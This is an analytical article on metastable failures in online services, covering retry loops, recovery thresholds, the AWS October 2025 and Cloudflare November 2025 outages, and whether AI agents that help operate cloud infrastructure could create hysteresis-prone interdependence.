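Online services can also stay down after conditions return to normal, because handling a failure can create more work than the original demand did. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) defines a metastable failure as an outage that sustains itself after its trigger is gone, and describes examples from Facebook.

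*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in terms of load, the work that arrives each second, and capacity, the work a service can do each second. A trigger pushes load above capacity, either by raising load, as a burst of visitors does, or by lowering capacity, as a faulty update can. A service recovers from an ordinary overload once the trigger ends, but in a metastable failure a feedback loop keeps load above capacity afterwards.

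Retries cause the most common feedback loop. If a client, the program that sends a request, gets no answer within a time limit, it sends the request again. The extra requests lengthen the queue, so more requests time out and more clients retry.

Other loops reduce capacity. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database. They time out before the database can return the answers that would refill the cache, so the cache stays empty even after its servers are working again.

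Brooker (2021), an engineer writing on his own blog, welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty. He wrote that similar failures were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

### Two thresholds from retries

A hypothetical service can handle 1,000 requests per second. When it is overloaded, every request times out, and clients try each request up to three times before giving up.

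As demand rises from a low level, each request succeeds at the first attempt, so the service works until demand passes 1,000 requests per second. At 1,050 it fails, and each new request produces three attempts, or 3,150 per second. If demand then falls to 900, clients still make 2,700 attempts per second and all of them time out. The service recovers only when demand falls below about 333, because three attempts per request then total less than 1,000 per second.

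| New requests per second | Attempts per second if the service is working | Attempts per second if it has failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 900 | Works, whatever its past state |
| 340 | 340 | 1,020 | Stays in its past state |
| 700 | 700 | 2,100 | Stays in its past state |
| 950 | 950 | 2,850 | Stays in its past state |
| 1,050 | 1,050 | 3,150 | Fails, whatever its past state |

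Between 333 and 1,000 the service is bistable, and its response to demand shows hysteresis.

Huang and colleagues derive a general rule. A service always recovers once its trigger ends if its normal load is below

normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity).

In the example, the first factor is 3 and the second is 1. If overload also halved capacity, the second factor would be 2 and the safe level would fall to 167. With unlimited retries, there is no safe level. The rule guarantees recovery below the safe level, but a service above it may also recover if the loop does not reach full strength.

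Huang and colleagues call a service vulnerable when it normally runs above the safe level. Operators accept this because staying below that level is expensive. In the example, staying below 333 would leave two thirds of the capacity idle.

Such a service can fail without a rise in demand. In a presentation of their work, Huang and colleagues describe a service with a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 700. Other programs on the same machines temporarily reduce its capacity to 600. Retries then double the load to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

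#### Closing the gap

Allowing fewer retries raises the recovery threshold. If each request gets at most two attempts, the threshold is 500, and with only one attempt there is no gap between the collapse and recovery thresholds. Limiting retries as a share of total traffic keeps most of their benefit. If clients may add retries equal to at most 10% of new requests, the load never exceeds 1.1 times demand, and the service recovers once demand falls below 909.

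Backoff makes clients wait longer between attempts, which can give a short trigger time to end before the retries arrive. It does not change the recovery threshold in the example, because each new request still eventually leads to three attempts. Backoff has a lasting effect if clients send nothing new while they wait. For example, 10,000 clients with one unanswered request each make 2,000 attempts per second if they try every 5 seconds, but only 500 if they try every 20 seconds.

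Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that the service can complete the rest. At a demand of 700, the failed service receives 2,100 attempts per second. If it rejects the excess immediately, using little capacity to do so, it can complete 1,000 per second. That is more than the 700 new requests arriving each second, so the retries die out and the service recovers without any fall in demand. Operators can also block traffic by hand until demand is below 333, then let it return to 700. To recover by adding capacity alone, they would have to more than double it, to 2,100.

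Amazon used load shedding during an outage of its DynamoDB database in September 2015. According to Fortune (2015), storage servers took themselves offline because the service that assigned their data did not respond in time. Amazon could add capacity and restart only after it paused requests to that service.

### Experiments, incidents and models

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry failure on MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Clients completed about 6,200 operations per second, waited up to 3 seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processing power by 80% for 10 seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 per second, while successful operations fell to about 600. The database did not recover after the researchers restored full power, although they kept the test running for 500 seconds.

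The database recovered instead of staying down when the researchers reduced processing power by 78% rather than 80%, when the reduction lasted 9 seconds rather than 10, and when demand was about 30% lower. So the same database with the same demand can end up working or failed. The runs do not locate the recovery threshold, because the researchers did not lower demand after a failure.

A load test at Twitter comes closer to a test for hysteresis. The loop involved garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory it no longer uses. A longer queue filled more memory, which led to longer pauses and an even longer queue. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below what it had been shortly before the test's peak, but the share of successful requests kept falling. The service was therefore failing at a lower load than it had handled earlier. The operators restarted it, so nobody knows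 how long the failure would have lasted.

#### The incident survey

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 cases that they judged to be metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The Twitter case brought the total to 22 incidents at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

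Their table gives durations for 18 incidents, ranging from about 10 minutes to just over three days, with a median of 5.6 hours. About 45% of triggers involved engineers' errors or hidden software bugs, and about 35% involved load surges. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents, and operators directly reduced load in more than 55%.

The survey does not show how common metastable failures are among all outages. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, and some reports had too little detail for Huang and colleagues to be sure that a feedback loop was present. Unlike the other cases, the shortest one, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, recovered by itself when the trigger ended, as their rule predicts for a lightly loaded system.

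#### Predicting when a service will get stuck

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, modelled a single server that completes 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds and retry three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds. The queue was still full 600 seconds after demand returned to 9.5.

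A request behind 90 others waits about 9 seconds, so in a longer queue most answers arrive after the time limit. Without retries, the queue would always drain, because the server completes requests faster than new ones arrive.

When Alvaro and colleagues reduced demand to 8 requests per second, the server recovered quickly. Under the general rule, recovery is guaranteed only below 2.5 requests per second, because each request can lead to four attempts. But a queue can shrink at a demand of 8 only if requests average fewer than 1.25 attempts, so retries must have been far below their maximum. The safe level can therefore be much lower than the actual recovery threshold.

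In this model a failed server eventually recovers by chance, as small networks do in the model of Majdandzic and colleagues, but the expected wait can be very long. Alvaro and colleagues calculate how this wait depends on the server's settings. They report that models with three or fewer servers reproduce many of the problems seen at a large cloud company.

Two other papers from 2025 aim to find vulnerable services before they fail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and test versions of a service. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model that predicts whether a system has metastable states.

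### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 continued for about twelve hours after engineers repaired the first fault. AWS published its own account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

The first fault was in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses. Two copies of an automated program were updating DynamoDB's addresses at the same time. One was running late and overwrote the new addresses with an old set. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region, and engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

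| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work for the system that manages physical servers and begin restarting its machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | This system is in contact with all its servers again |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
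| 1:50 p.m. | EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, is back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends, according to AWS |

The system that got stuck, DropletWorkflow Manager, holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs DynamoDB. During the first fault, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

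When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it has all the parts of a metastable failure: the trigger was gone, repeated work kept the system overloaded, and the system recovered after engineers reduced incoming work and cleared the queues. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and almost two hours passed before they began.

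The later delays had other causes. The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers had a large backlog, which it cleared after engineers reduced its load. A second feedback loop affected load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. New servers came into use before their network settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. This put more load on the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered the automatic removal of working capacity. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic removal.

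According to Amazon's running update, all services were back at 3:01 p.m., slightly later than the time given in the summary. Some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until the next morning.

### Circular dependence is a different problem

Two services are circularly dependent if neither can start without the other. If both go down, reducing demand does not bring them back, because each is still missing the other. Operators need a way to start one of them independently, just as black-start plants can start without power from the grid.

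The October outage included a problem of this kind, because engineers had to repair some of their tools before they could finish repairing the service. By 1:15 a.m., temporary fixes had let some internal services connect to DynamoDB again and had repaired internal tools, which AWS says "unblocked further recovery". AWS had designed the program that updates DNS to depend on as little as possible, so that it would be available in any recovery, but the precaution did not help because that program caused the fault.

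An AWS outage in December 2021 combined overload with a dependence of this kind. Huang and colleagues classify it as a metastable failure lasting 9.3 hours, in which network overload led to timeouts and retries. According to AWS (2021), its internal network also carried its monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services, so the tools for finding the fault relied on the faulty network.

The cache and database fall between the two problems because each depends on the other only at high load. Operators can break this circular dependency by shedding load until demand falls below 300 requests per second, at which point the database can answer in time and refill the cache.

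### Outages of AI model services

An AI service can be unavailable while its models are running normally, because requests pass through several other systems first. One such system is Cloudflare's network, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) described the network's failure on 18 November 2025 in detail but did not name the customers affected.

A change to database permissions more than doubled the number of entries in a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software that routes traffic could accept at most 200. The software failed when the new file exceeded that limit, and users began to see errors at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare's data store, its login service for companies and its test for human visitors also stopped because they relied on the same software. Without that test, most customers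 could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings.

At 13:05, engineers let the data store and the company login service bypass the failed software. They distributed a correct file at 14:30, and most traffic returned. Ten minutes later, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overloaded the dashboard until engineers increased its capacity at about 15:30. All services were normal at 17:06, more than two and a half hours after the main repair. Cloudflare also had to restart services that were still in a faulty state, so retries explain only part of the delay.

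Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases such files in stages and automatically restores the old version if problems appear. Snapstone makes this kind of trigger less likely but does not limit retries after a failure.

#### Three providers on the same day

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the operators' explanations from their statements and status pages.

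| Service | Fault reported by the operator | Recovery (Pacific Time) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | Routing error from about 7:43 a.m. | Fix at about 8:17 a.m., followed by a second period of errors |
| Claude | Unspecified infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. |
| Grok | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | Some services down for about three and a half hours |

Anthropic restored its Claude models at different times. One of its updates, quoted in Republic World's *Global AI Blackout*, listed only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as still affected.

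SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected other companies too. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers had not identified one. Even a shared supplier would not make the three services interdependent, because its failure could bring them all down at once without one service's failure causing another's.

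Less public detail is available about more recent outages. On 23 November 2026, errors affected all the main Claude models. Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes, but service took another hour to return to normal, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, an independent outage tracker. Two days later, ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). Neither page gives a cause. The hour after Anthropic's fix could have been due to retries, a backlog or a deliberately gradual return.

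### When programs retry or switch provider

Retries by automated clients multiply when more than one layer of software makes them. Suppose an AI agent tries each failed step three times, and its software library also sends each request three times. The service then receives nine attempts for each step. In the earlier example, the recovery threshold would fall from 333 to 111 steps per second. This calculation and the next are illustrations, not measurements of real agents.

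Clients can also switch to another provider. Suppose two providers can each handle 1,000 requests per second and one of them fails. If each was receiving 450, the other can take over all 900. But if each was receiving 600, the other now receives 1,200 and fails too. If clients then make three attempts per request, divided between the two providers, the providers together face 3,600 attempts per second. Their combined capacity is 2,000, so they stay overloaded even after engineers have repaired the first. They recover when total demand falls below about 667 requests per second.

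Switching therefore protects users if the remaining provider has enough spare capacity, but can spread the outage if it does not. Brummitt and colleagues found a similar trade-off for links between power grids. The operators' explanations for 3 September, as Xinhua reports them, include no figures for retries or for requests arriving from another provider, so readers cannot tell from them whether switching contributed to the overlap.

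### Overload compared with percolation

A service with retries and the two-layer network of Min and Goh both have a collapse threshold and a separate recovery threshold. A node in the network stays down because it has no route to a resource it needs, while an overloaded service may stay down even with every route intact. During the Cloudflare outage, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw errors from servers that had failed to process requests but no sign of lost network connections.

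Adding links or sources helps a collapsed network restart, whereas an overloaded service needs less traffic or more capacity. Min and Goh's model cannot represent overload because its sources have unlimited capacity.

Metastable failure can also occur in a single server with a queue and retrying clients, without a second network, so an outage that outlasts its cause is not evidence of interdependence. In October 2025, the leases expired because of a dependency on DynamoDB, but the dependency AWS describes ran in only one direction. The lease manager stayed down because of its own queue, whereas in a percolation model it would have recovered as soon as DynamoDB returned.

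## Whether AI agent systems have the same structure

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, usually with tools such as databases, code editors and web browsers. Many agents run on the same model services and cloud platforms, and companies now use agents to help operate those platforms. If the agents and platforms need each other to work, they might form interdependent networks, which could collapse abruptly and be hard to restart.

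That argument depends on five premises. The table shows what would happen if one of them were false and the others true.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Agents stop when a shared service stops | Agents keep working through an outage of the service |
| The service depends on agents in return | Agents stop together, then resume when the service returns |
| Each side needs many of its own parts working together | Service declines gradually as damage grows, and recovers along the same path |
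| Substitutes and buffers are few | Short outages do not spread, and the dependence may be too weak to cause a jump |
| Restarting needs the side that is down | Outside help can restart the system, even after an abrupt collapse |

### Agents that stop together

On 2 June 2026, errors affected several of Anthropic's services at once, including its programming agent, Claude Code, and the interface through which other companies use its models. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, wrote that programmers lost their coding agents and that company systems built on the interface received error messages. This is one firm's description, not a measurement, but it is plausible because an agent that sends every decision to a remote model cannot continue when that model is unavailable.

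Such an outage looks abrupt because many agents depend on one service. If 10,000 agents rely on one model service, all 10,000 stop when it does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. But the loss is just the number of agents that use the service, and there is no threshold at which slightly more damage turns a small loss into a large one. The agents can resume when the service returns, apart from delays caused by retries and backlogs. Spreading them evenly over two independent providers would halve the loss from a single outage.

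Agents can also fail together while the service is running. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. This is also a common-cause failure, since no agent's failure has to bring down another.

### Agents that help run the services

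The dependence is mutual only if cloud and model services also need agents. Several companies have published accounts of using agents in their operations, but the figures are self-reported, and some come from promotional posts.

Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder to failures in its CI/CD system, which tests and deploys changes to the company's software. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It starts several subordinate agents that search logs, measurements and recent code changes at the same time. Claude often proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews and deploys. Claude normally helps decide whether to wake an engineer, but fixed rules trigger the alerts, so a fault still raises an alarm if Claude is down.

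Palcuie, an engineer on the team that keeps Claude running, is more cautious. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk published in August 2026, he says he now turns to Claude before he looks at his monitoring charts. On one New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug. But when people ask him whether Claude fixes incidents, he says no and notes that his team is still hiring.

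In Palcuie's experience, Claude's main weakness is mistaking an effect for a cause. The servers that run Claude store intermediate results so that they do not have to process each conversation from the beginning. When they lose these results, the extra work overloads them, and requests roughly double just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that the company needed more servers, although Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. The same mistake would be harmful in a metastable failure, where the extra load is also a result of the fault.

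Microsoft reports that its own agent works more independently. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) states that more than 3,000 internal services use the agent, which has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. The post advertises a free trial, and "up to" may describe the best services rather than the average. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, more than 20 times the 35,000 incidents that Microsoft counted as mitigated in March 2026. Use may have grown quickly, but the two posts probably also count different things.

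The Azure agent helps with repairs but runs on Microsoft's cloud, so a large enough failure there could stop the agent. However, Microsoft says it added the agent to established workflows without replacing them. If the agent stopped, staff would work more slowly but could still follow those workflows.

#### Weeks or minutes

Agents also write much of the software. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its testing system can keep up with this volume only with the help of agents.

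A reasonable objection is that a halt in writing code takes weeks to matter, while outages unfold in minutes. If every coding agent stopped for an afternoon, the software already in service would continue to run. Using agents to write new features therefore does not create a dependency link as Buldyrev and colleagues define it.

The objection is weaker for repairs. A first analysis after 14 minutes is early enough to shorten an outage that lasts hours, and the fix may itself be code. If Claude went down while the CI/CD system was also faulty, engineers would have to diagnose the testing system without Claude, which usually does the first analysis. That could delay the release of a fix for Claude. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes such a case.

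The documented uses therefore resemble recovery coupling more than a cascade, because losing the agents slows repairs but does not by itself bring down working services. Some uses are exceptions, as agents have begun to act on running systems. One Anthropic engineer lets an agent adjust how much traffic a new feature receives, so a faulty decision could cause an outage directly.

### Whether the parts need each other

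Two coupled networks collapse abruptly because a node works only if it and its partner are both linked to a working core. An agent faces a similar requirement when its task needs several services at once. Anthropic's on-call agent draws on measurement charts, a log store, a paging service, a code repository, a system that manages servers and the chat program Slack. Suppose it needed all six and each worked independently with the same probability. All six would be available 53% of the time if that probability were 90%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 50%.

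The real requirement is probably looser. An agent without its log store can still read recent code changes, and a slower diagnosis may be good enough. But an agent cannot work without the model or some channel for receiving requests. Applying the theory would require knowing how many services an agent can lose before it becomes useless, and the companies' accounts do not give that number.

Agents can also depend on each other by copying each other's choices. Researchers have studied this in large populations of agents by measuring their opinions and choices. These experiments can show whether such a population has two stable states and whether its history matters. They did not measure outages, so they do not show whether agents stop working when other agents fail.

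#### Herding in song recommendations

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people, for 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents saw no one else's choices, to measure each song's own appeal, while 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In eight of these groups, the most popular songs also came first in the list.

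Seeing the counts moved the agents away from their independent judgement, and groups under identical conditions ended up with different favourites. The average shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs came first. More capable models herded less, so the newest models may be less affected than those tested.

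In 15 of 16 human groups, choices in the second half of the experiment matched the songs' own appeal more closely than choices in the first half. Some agent groups moved towards the songs' own appeal and others moved away, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

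These results show that early choices have lasting effects, but they don't test for hysteresis. Every group started with no recommendations, and the counts could only grow. A test would have required strengthening the social influence and then weakening it again in the same group. Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer experiment might have shown more correction.

#### Conventions on networks

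In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents each choose one of two words and try to match. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. Querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive with up to 100,000 agents, so the researchers used tables of the probability that each of four models would choose each word, given every possible memory.

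The researchers started with a population that agreed on one word and made a fixed share of the agents insist on the other. They looked for the smallest share that overturned the convention in half the runs. On the network with the most uneven degrees, the median of this smallest share was 3% when the insistent agents were hubs, 16% when they were random nodes and 35% when they had few links.

Passaro and colleagues tested both words as the starting convention. In most cases, either word lasted as long as no agents insisted on the other, so two states were stable under the same conditions. An earlier analysis of the same four models, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), also found that both conventions are stable in large populations for many word pairs, while for others only the word the model is biased toward is stable.

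This is bistability, but Passaro and colleagues never removed the insistent agents after the convention had changed, so they did not test whether it would change back. The new convention should survive the agents' removal wherever both conventions are stable, which would be hysteresis, but that is an inference from separate runs.

#### Experiments in both directions

Two other studies varied a condition in both directions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed 50 agents, which had no memory of earlier rounds, each other's positions and asked them to choose between two opinions. The researchers also added stubborn agents that always supported one side. The number of stubborn agents started at 30 on one side, fell to zero and rose to 30 on the other side, and then the researchers reversed the process.

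With Google's model Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opposing positions on gender, the majority switched at a different number of stubborn agents in each direction. With the same number of stubborn agents, either position could hold the majority, depending on what had happened before. This meets the definition of hysteresis, although it concerns opinions rather than the collapse of a network.

Sweeping too fast can produce a false hysteresis loop because the group lags behind the changing condition. At most settings, De Marzo and colleagues allowed only 50 update steps before measuring. If each step updates one randomly chosen agent, as in their main experiments, more than a third of the agents would not yet have had a chance to change their opinion.

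A simpler test, in which the researchers added stubborn agents and later removed them, gives better evidence. In one case, the group kept its new opinion after 35 stubborn agents were removed. On a question about renewable energy, however, the majority changed back once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

De Marzo and colleagues could also predict which opinions would behave in this way. Let m be the difference between the shares of agents on the two sides, β the strength of their tendency to conform, and h the model's own bias. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely follows

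P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h))).

This is also the formula for a simple model of a magnet. The formula allows two stable majorities only if β is greater than 1 and the bias h is small enough. At β = 2, for example, the limit on the bias is h ≈ 0.27, which equals the pull of a majority of about 63 to 37. Of the 100 opinion pairs tested, more than 60% were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for the ChatGPT model.

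The second two-way study, *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), used smaller models. It asked 30 agents whether they accepted a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston. It raised the share of permanent believers from zero, then lowered it to zero again. Once the whole group believed the prediction, it kept believing it even with no permanent believers left. The hysteresis loop was larger for less plausible predictions, and with one of the two models, a plausible prediction produced no loop.

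This experiment did not find a threshold at which the group abandoned the belief. The belief persisted when the pressure reached zero, and Banerjee and Moghaddas did not add agents that opposed it. They also asked believers whether they would abandon the belief but asked the others whether they would adopt it, so a single agent's answer could depend on its past. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, agents had no such memory, so the hysteresis came from the group.

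Bistability also appears when agents respond to rewards. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 20 agents in a setup where a controller pulled them towards one goal and a payment pulled them towards another. The group followed whichever pull was clearly stronger. When the two were about equal, the group was bistable. The 72 runs covered separate settings and did not follow the group as conditions changed in one direction and then back, so they do not show whether it has hysteresis.

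#### Cascades of work

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on tasks together. They measured how much further work each step caused, such as a subtask passed to another agent or a correction. Most of these cascades were small and a few were very large. Their frequency fell with size roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 2 and 3.

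In interdependent networks at the collapse threshold, the corresponding exponent for trees of failures is 3/2, so large cascades are relatively more common than in the agent teams Venkatesh and Cui studied. The power law they found is therefore not evidence that agent teams are near such a threshold. The cascades in agent teams also consist of work, some of it useful, rather than failures.

None of these studies tested the premise directly. To do so, researchers would need to take a team of agents that rely on each other to complete tasks, disable some of them, restore them, and measure how much work the team completed at each stage.

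### An illustrative model of repair by agents

A small model shows how the premises fit together. It is an illustration built for this purpose, not a published finding.

Let S be the share of services that are up. Working services fail at rate d, and failed services return at rate r when the full repair capacity is available. A share ε of that capacity needs no agents. The rest comes from agents that need two working services at once, such as a model and a log store. If each is up with probability S, independently of the other, both are up with probability S². This gives

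dS/dt = −dS + r(ε + (1 − ε)S²)(1 − S).

The first term is the loss of working services, and the second is the return of failed ones. In a steady state the two are equal, so

d/r = (ε/S + (1 − ε)S)(1 − S).

Two stable states are possible only if the same value of d/r occurs at three different values of S, with the middle one unstable. The curve on the right must then fall, rise and fall again as S increases. Setting its slope to zero gives the turning points:

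S²(1 − 2S) = ε/(1 − ε).

The left side has a maximum of 1/27, at S = 1/3. Two stable states therefore require ε to be below 1/28, or about 3.6%.

Suppose ε is 1%. As failures become more frequent, the working share declines to 48% at d/r ≈ 0.258 and then drops to 4%. When failures become rarer again, the share rises slowly to 11% at d/r ≈ 0.178 and then jumps to 77%. A working system survives as long as the full repair rate is at least 3.9 times the failure rate, but a collapsed one restarts only when that rate reaches 5.6 times the failure rate.

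| Repair capacity that needs no agents (ε) | Collapses when d/r rises above | Recovers when d/r falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | No recovery |
| 0.1% | 0.251 | 0.061 |
| 1% | 0.258 | 0.178 |
| 2% | 0.267 | 0.236 |
| 3.6% | 0.286 | 0.286 |

Repair capacity that works without agents hardly changes the collapse threshold but greatly changes the recovery threshold. Sources have the same effect in Min and Goh's model.

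#### Mutual dependence without a joint requirement

Now suppose that an agent needs only one working service. S² becomes S, and the steady state is

d/r = (ε/S + 1 − ε)(1 − S).

Both brackets shrink as S grows, so each value of d/r has exactly one working share, and the system returns to it whether it was previously better or worse. There is no jump or hysteresis for any ε above zero, however small, so mutual dependence alone does not produce two thresholds. It does still reduce service. With ε = 1% and d/r = 0.5, about 50% of services are up, compared with 67% if repairs needed no agents.

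If agents need more than two services at once, hysteresis becomes possible at higher values of ε. For m services, the condition is

ε/(1 − ε) < ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(m + 1).

With six services, a second stable state requires ε to be below 8.7%. This limit approaches 11.9% as m grows. So in this model, 12% of normal repair capacity is enough to rule out a second stable state, however many services the agents need.

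#### A long outage without hysteresis

The thresholds in the table are far above the failure rate of a reliable service. If services are normally up 99.9% of the time, d/r is about 0.001. When ε is small, the recovery threshold with two required services is about 2√ε, so a collapse at this failure rate would be permanent only if ε were below about one part in four million.

Recovery could still be very slow. Suppose an average repair takes an hour at full capacity, and an outage takes down every service at once. If repairs need no agents, half the services are back after about 42 minutes. Recovering half takes about 16 hours at ε = 1% and almost a week at ε = 0.01%. The system has only one stable state in all three cases, so the delays come from slow repair, not hysteresis.

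The model leaves out much that matters in practice. It treats all services as equally important, although a few, such as login and network addressing, support most of the others. It also has no backlog of unfinished work. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026), a theoretical study of an AI system's operating loop, includes one. In its simulation, the system collapsed as the load rose to about 0.50 on the model's scale. When the load fell again, the system stayed down even below the calculated recovery threshold, because it still had a backlog to clear. The longer the collapse lasts, the harder it is to reverse. The collapse is caused by overload, as when retries flood a service, and does not require agents to repair the services they use.

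### Who can repair without agents

The value of ε depends on what can substitute for the agents, which at present is mainly people. During the June outage, according to Thoughtworks, programmers joked that they would have to "actually write code" again. They were slower without agents but could still work.

According to Microsoft, its customer InEight reports that Microsoft's agent cut the time needed to investigate incidents by 80%. By that figure, people working without the agent would take five times as long, and so provide roughly 20% of normal capacity. That is well above the 12% at which the model rules out a second stable state. The estimate assumes that investigation takes up the whole repair and that staff are as skilled as before they had the agent. The 80% figure also comes from a Microsoft advertisement.

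Anthropic's core service does not seem to need Claude to restart, at least for now, so the premise that restarting needs the side that is down does not hold here. The biography that accompanies Palcuie's talk describes his job as fixing Claude without Claude when it goes down. His team may then lose its fastest way of searching the logs, but it still has its charts, commands and experience.

Other buffers vary by system. A second model provider helps if it has spare capacity, and agents that only advise engineers are easier to do without than agents that act alone. The most direct evidence would be repair times during an outage of the agents themselves, which Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts do not include.

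#### Skills that fade

People may become less able to take over from agents. Palcuie worries that senior engineers will lose practice if Claude handles most incidents, and that junior engineers will never learn from the easy ones. Both groups may then be badly prepared for a fault that the model cannot fix. Reid and colleagues also discuss skill loss as a risk of relying on agents.

An operator would not notice this in normal service, because with d/r at 0.001, about 99.9% of services are up whether ε is 20% or 0.01%. The difference appears only after a large outage that also stops the agents, just as a fault in a black-start power station appears only in a blackout.

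Lost skills may also be hard to regain. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a mathematical model with two stable states, one with low AI adoption and high skill, and one with high adoption and low skill. A temporary change that favours adoption can move people into the second state, where they remain after conditions return to normal. If engineers behaved this way, ε would itself show hysteresis. Regular exercises in which staff repair services without agents would preserve some of their skill and show how fast they can still do it.

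### Analogy or shared mechanism

Writers on the risks of multi-agent systems agree that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they describe different mechanisms of failure. Reid and colleagues list six ways a group of agents inside one organisation can fail. For example, an unreliable agent can pass its errors on to others, or agents can confirm each other's mistakes instead of checking them. These are failures of communication and judgement. The list does not include a loop in which agents and the infrastructure they run on cause each other to fail.

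Passaro and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, for the similar view that the safety of AI agent systems depends on collective outcomes as much as on the behaviour of individual models. This is a reason to study the whole system, but it does not imply that the system has a collapse threshold.

De Marzo and colleagues go further and claim a shared mechanism, but with magnets rather than interdependent infrastructure. They have good grounds for the claim, because they measured how individual agents respond to a majority, used the magnet formula to calculate how many stubborn agents would tip the group, and found that the observed numbers clustered around the predictions. Venkatesh and Cui make a looser comparison, between the way agents gather around popular ideas and the growth of networks in which well-connected nodes gain more links.

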